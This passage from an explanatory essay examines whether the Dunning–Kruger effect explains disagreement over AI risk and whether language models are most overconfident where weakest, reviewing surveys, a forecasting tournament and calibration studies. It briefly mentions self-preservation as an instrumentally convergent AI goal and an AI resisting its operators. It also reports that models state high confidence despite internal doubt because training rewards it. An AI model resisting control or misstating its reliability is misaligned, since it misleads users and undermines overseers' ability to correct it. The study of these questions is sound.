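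In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People more familiar with the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

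None of this tests the Dunning–Kruger effect, because Field collected neither scores on a knowledge test nor respondents' estimates of their own scores. The familiarity ratings are self-reports, and a respondent who ticks "never heard of it" is admitting a gap in knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of being unaware of one.

The survey doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes complacency either. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who know a field's vocabulary tend to believe in the field, whether or not it is sound. People who know astrological terms, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the sample, perhaps ten people, and most came through the fellowship program that supported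 the study. They were far more familiar with the safety terms and far more worried than the academics, so this small group could account for much of the link. Field also had participants read a short passage about AI, usually one arguing that it is dangerous, and their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of education, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

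The other camp can cite the same survey, because the safety researchers reported somewhat less familiarity with machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. This is weak evidence because the survey included so few safety researchers. Also, 41 percent of all respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields. The survey also does not show that someone needs to know such models to judge whether an AI system might resist its operators.

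The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing whether ignorance explains the disagreement. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were specialists in various dangers, and the other half were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3 percent.

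The organizers paid participants to forecast and to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If missing information were the only cause of the disagreement, the gap should have narrowed once each side had heard the other's best case.

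Participants and critics disagreed about how much of that case anyone had understood. One participant said afterward that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critiques. Critics on the other side thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI or about the arguments for danger. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Ignorance may therefore be part of the explanation, but the tournament gives no reason to think it was mainly on one side.

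The organizers have since scored some of the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI would improve. But the results don't show whether anyone's estimate of extinction risk was right, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of AI.

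In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used an AI system to answer 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, and a second study with 452 people repeated the findings. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This happened even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and often just pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

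Dunning may have had this study in mind when he told Nautilus that one group had found a reversed effect, in which the best performers were more overconfident than the worst. In the abstract by Fernandes and colleagues, however, the extra overconfidence went with knowledge of AI rather than high scores, and the link between low scores and overestimation disappeared instead of reversing. The result is a poor argument against confident engineers, because people who know a lot about AI are on both sides of the risk dispute. The study measured how well participants judged their answers to logic problems, and nobody has shown that the same people misjudge the future of AI.

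### What a fair version of the charge would need

A critic who wanted to apply the label properly would start with a specific question that has a known answer and matters to the dispute. Dunning told McGill University that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than uninformed, so the critic should look for a definite error. For example, a person who fears AI may believe that engineers write a chatbot's goals into it line by line. A person who dismisses the fear may believe that the arguments for danger require AI to be conscious, but Yampolskiy points out that they do not.

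To support the charge, the critic would need the opponent's answers, how sure the opponent was of each, and a reason to think that the error affects the opponent's conclusion. If the charge concerns forecasting, the evidence should be a full record of dated predictions with probabilities. A handful of misses chosen by a rival, like those that Alexander and Pinker hold against each other, is some evidence, but such a selection could make almost anyone look bad. The critic would also have to put the same questions to people on their own side to tell whether the opponent is unusually ignorant or the questions are hard for everyone.

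A critic who has listed an opponent's specific mistakes no longer needs the label. Dunning never meant it for opponents. "The effect is about us, not them," he wrote to the McGill University article's author, adding that its lesson was always to be "humble and cautious about ourselves."

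## Whether language models are most overconfident where they are weakest

Researchers can collect thousands of answers from a language model with a confidence rating for each, data a critic rarely has about an opponent. Several groups have used such ratings to report a Dunning–Kruger effect in models. Most of these studies compare average confidence with average accuracy, so they are open to the same objection as the 1999 charts.

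### How researchers measure a model's confidence

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by asking it to answer a question and rate how confident it is, often from 0 to 100. They call this number the model's stated confidence. A model also computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that it might write next, and some companies let researchers see these probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their internal probabilities on the same questions. But Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the two about equally well calibrated in three models. Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a GPT model's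 confidence ratings on standard tasks exceeded its accuracy by about 11 points, while its ratings of its own ability exceeded its accuracy by less than one point.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

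Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and 0.2 means confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the error, so researchers also subtract accuracy from average confidence to measure overconfidence.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence ratings are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One states 90 percent confidence every time and is right 90 percent of the time, so its ECE is 0. The other is right 80 percent of the time, and states 95 percent confidence when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, which is much worse, but a user could tell from its ratings exactly which answers to trust, which is impossible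 with the first model because it rates every answer the same.

### Averages and individual answers

Some researchers test whether less accurate models are more overconfident. Others compare one model's results on different tasks. Like the quartile charts, both comparisons show a Dunning–Kruger pattern whenever confidence varies less than accuracy, even if no model is worse than another at spotting its mistakes.

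Researchers can also check, answer by answer, whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Only this comparison bears directly on the dual-burden account, which holds that people who lack a skill cannot recognize their own errors. If the account applied to models, weaker models should be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Early reports of the effect

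Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023), in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 40 questions on subjects such as common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. GPT-4 was highly confident on all 40 and got 15 wrong. LLaMA-13B, a much smaller model, was highly confident on 28 questions before answering them, and got 23 of those wrong. Singh and colleagues saw a resemblance to the Dunning–Kruger effect but warned that their evidence was not definitive.

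*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) used a larger test, in which six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance more than GPT-4o did. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than about Python or JavaScript.

The paper's correlations are harder to interpret. One table gives a correlation of 0.775 between overestimation and true performance, which would mean that better performers overestimate themselves more. But the caption defines "overestimation" as the difference between absolute and relative confidence. The researchers measured relative confidence by having models choose which of two questions they were more confident about, then turning the choices into scores like chess ratings. The table also gives identical correlations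 and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. A p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 languages, but the same correlation with six models would give about 0.07, so the row for models looks like a mistake. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical.

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, had nine models judge 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false. They considered stated confidence unreliable, so they measured a model's perceived ability by how often it gave a definite verdict. Llama-7B gave verdicts on up to 88 percent of claims, and about 60 percent of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o's verdicts were right up to 89 percent of the time, but it sometimes gave them on fewer than 40 percent of claims.

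This pattern is stronger than the one in the 1999 paper, where the weakest students' guesses were inflated but still lower than the best students' guesses. It also concerns how often models give verdicts, whereas the students estimated their own performance. A fact-checker who rules on 40 claims out of 100 and gets 36 right is being selective, but has not underestimated herself. Skipping difficult claims can raise a model's accuracy on the rest, though the trend remained when Qazi and colleagues compared models on a shared set of claims. Their results show that small models of that period gave more verdicts and got more of them wrong. One exception to the trend was OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering. It gave verdicts on 72 percent of claims and was right on 84 percent of those.

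### The case of Kimi K2

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, for 24,000 trials in all, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with every answer. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had by far the lowest accuracy and the greatest overconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | Gap | Reported standard deviation of confidence | Largest possible | Correlation of confidence with being right |
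|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 99.5 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 7.1 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9 | 97.9 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 14.3 | 0.175 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 0.104 |

Three of the four models had an average confidence between 95 and 100, so among them the gap between confidence and accuracy had to grow as accuracy fell. Without Kimi K2, the pattern is unclear, because the most accurate of the remaining models was more overconfident than the second most accurate. The last column doesn't support the dual-burden account either. Kimi K2's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right, but the relationship was even weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model.

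Kimi K2's scores are also hard to believe. It scored 6.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, and with 1,500 questions, luck is very unlikely to move that by more than three or four points. Most likely, the scoring program misread many of the model's answers and marked them wrong. If the model did at least as well as chance, and the program was as likely to misread right answers as wrong ones, then the program must have misread at least about three-quarters of the answers.

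The confidence ratings have a similar problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m × (100 − m)), which they reach only if every rating is 0 or 100. The standard deviations reported for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both exceed this limit. Either some recorded ratings were outside the scale, which could happen if the program picked up the wrong number from the output, or someone miscalculated the figures. Ghosh and Panday therefore can't rely on Claude's large spread as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

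Scoring errors of this kind do happen. Cacioli originally reported that among four small models, the more accurate a model was, the less its internal probabilities indicated whether it was right. A later comparison with human judgments showed that the automatic scoring had marked 53 percent of one model's correct answers as wrong, often because the model had put the right answer inside a longer sentence. After a correction, the rank correlation weakened from a perfect −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of trivia questions and disappeared on another.

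### Hard questions and unfamiliar languages

Michael and colleagues have better evidence on how overconfidence changes with difficulty. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions and registered their plans in advance. Average confidence was 88 percent, and average accuracy was 79 percent. Models were overconfident on difficult logic problems, while nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists had already found this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, in people.

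Those tests differed in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also devised one in which they could vary difficulty directly. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. They took the true chance from official US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2 percent and the true chance was 9.6 percent. When it only had to be within 20 years, the average stated chance was 80.5 percent and the true chance was 92.0 percent.

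All 11 models had similar accuracy on this test, except the smallest, which scored slightly lower, but their confidence differed greatly. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0 percent with a stated confidence of 79.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.0 percent with a stated confidence of 49.8 percent. Differences in accuracy therefore cannot explain the gap in their overconfidence. The researchers also calculated how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. One would expect a rate of 1 from a model whose confidence never changes, and Claude Haiku 3's rate was 0.996. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length, and 0.73 for the others.

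Other studies confirm that models become more overconfident as tasks get harder. In *Beyond Confidence*, all 12 models were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. Claude went from 2.5 points underconfident to 19.6 points overconfident, and a small Llama model went from 37.0 points overconfident to 53.4. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points outside English, and by more than 7 points in Swahili and Tamil. Confidence generally fell less than accuracy.

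Users therefore have good reason to be wary of a model's confidence on difficult or unfamiliar tasks. But these comparisons do not show that weaker models are worse at recognizing their own mistakes.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Some results suggest that more capable models' confidence better distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, the six most accurate of 12 models averaged 72.5 percent confidence when right and 69.4 percent when wrong, while the six least accurate averaged 79.6 and 79.5 percent. The contrast between the two groups fits the dual-burden account, but even the better models were only about three points less confident when wrong, a gap too small to be of much use to a doctor.

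In the life-expectancy test, stated confidence correlated with the true chance of success at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The difference is large, but the difficulty was clear from the question itself, since a 20-year margin is obviously easier to hit than a one-year margin. Recognizing this is a different skill from noticing that one has misremembered a fact.

A broader test, Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), found nearly the opposite ranking. In it, 20 models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The main measure was how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy but second on this measure, and GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on it. The difference in withdrawal rates rose with model size among GPT-5.4 models, fell among Qwen models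 and hardly changed among Gemma models.

The measure partly reflects how cautious a model is. Several Gemini models kept at least 95 percent of their answers, so they could hardly score well however good they were at detecting errors. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers although nearly all were right, and Cacioli left it out of the rankings. The results make it hard to argue that the weakest models are always the worst at detecting their errors, but they don't establish that the strongest models always are.

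How well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies greatly with the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which used 99 trivia questions, a randomly chosen right answer from DeepSeek had about a 95 percent chance of having a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. However, DeepSeek got only about nine questions wrong, so the estimate is rough. Recent models did far worse on a stranger task, working out which answer a 17-year-old had written. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.119 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o.

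Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities. They asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Knowing that one model was confident and another was not barely helped to predict which would do better. Most of the link between confidence and success came from questions on which all the models agreed.

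This suggests a simple reason for the Dunning–Kruger pattern among models. If a weak model and a strong one judge difficulty in much the same way, they will be confident about many of the same questions. The weak one will get more of them wrong, so it will be more overconfident without being any worse at judging difficulty. Moran and Whiting mostly asked models about questions they had not yet tried, so their results are weaker evidence of how well a model can spot an error after making it.

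### Guessing and the training that rewards it

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a related habit in the newest systems. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

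The most accurate model does not always guess the least. In Artificial Analysis's standings from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, with 57 percent of questions right, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.

These figures don't measure stated confidence. If a model rates its confidence at 30 percent and answers wrongly, the test still counts the answer as a guess. The rate can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (The Decoder) reports a 38-point fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

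Training can encourage guessing in a model of any ability. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer during training and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

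With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

Michael and colleagues note that training on human feedback may similarly teach models to state higher confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure. Ghosh and Panday suggest that rewards for confident answers explain Kimi K2's ratings, but they did not test this.

The 1999 account blames missing knowledge, so it does not cover this cause. A model may have information that an answer is doubtful and still state high confidence because training rewarded it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the worst failures in such cases, where accuracy was low and the internal probabilities were spread over many possible answers, but stated confidence was high. Moran and Whiting also found that on three of six tests, a simple statistical model using the text of a model's reasoning predicted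 success better than the model's own yes-or-no judgment did. In these cases, some of the information needed to judge the answer was already available, so better training might make stated confidence more accurate without first making the model better at the task.
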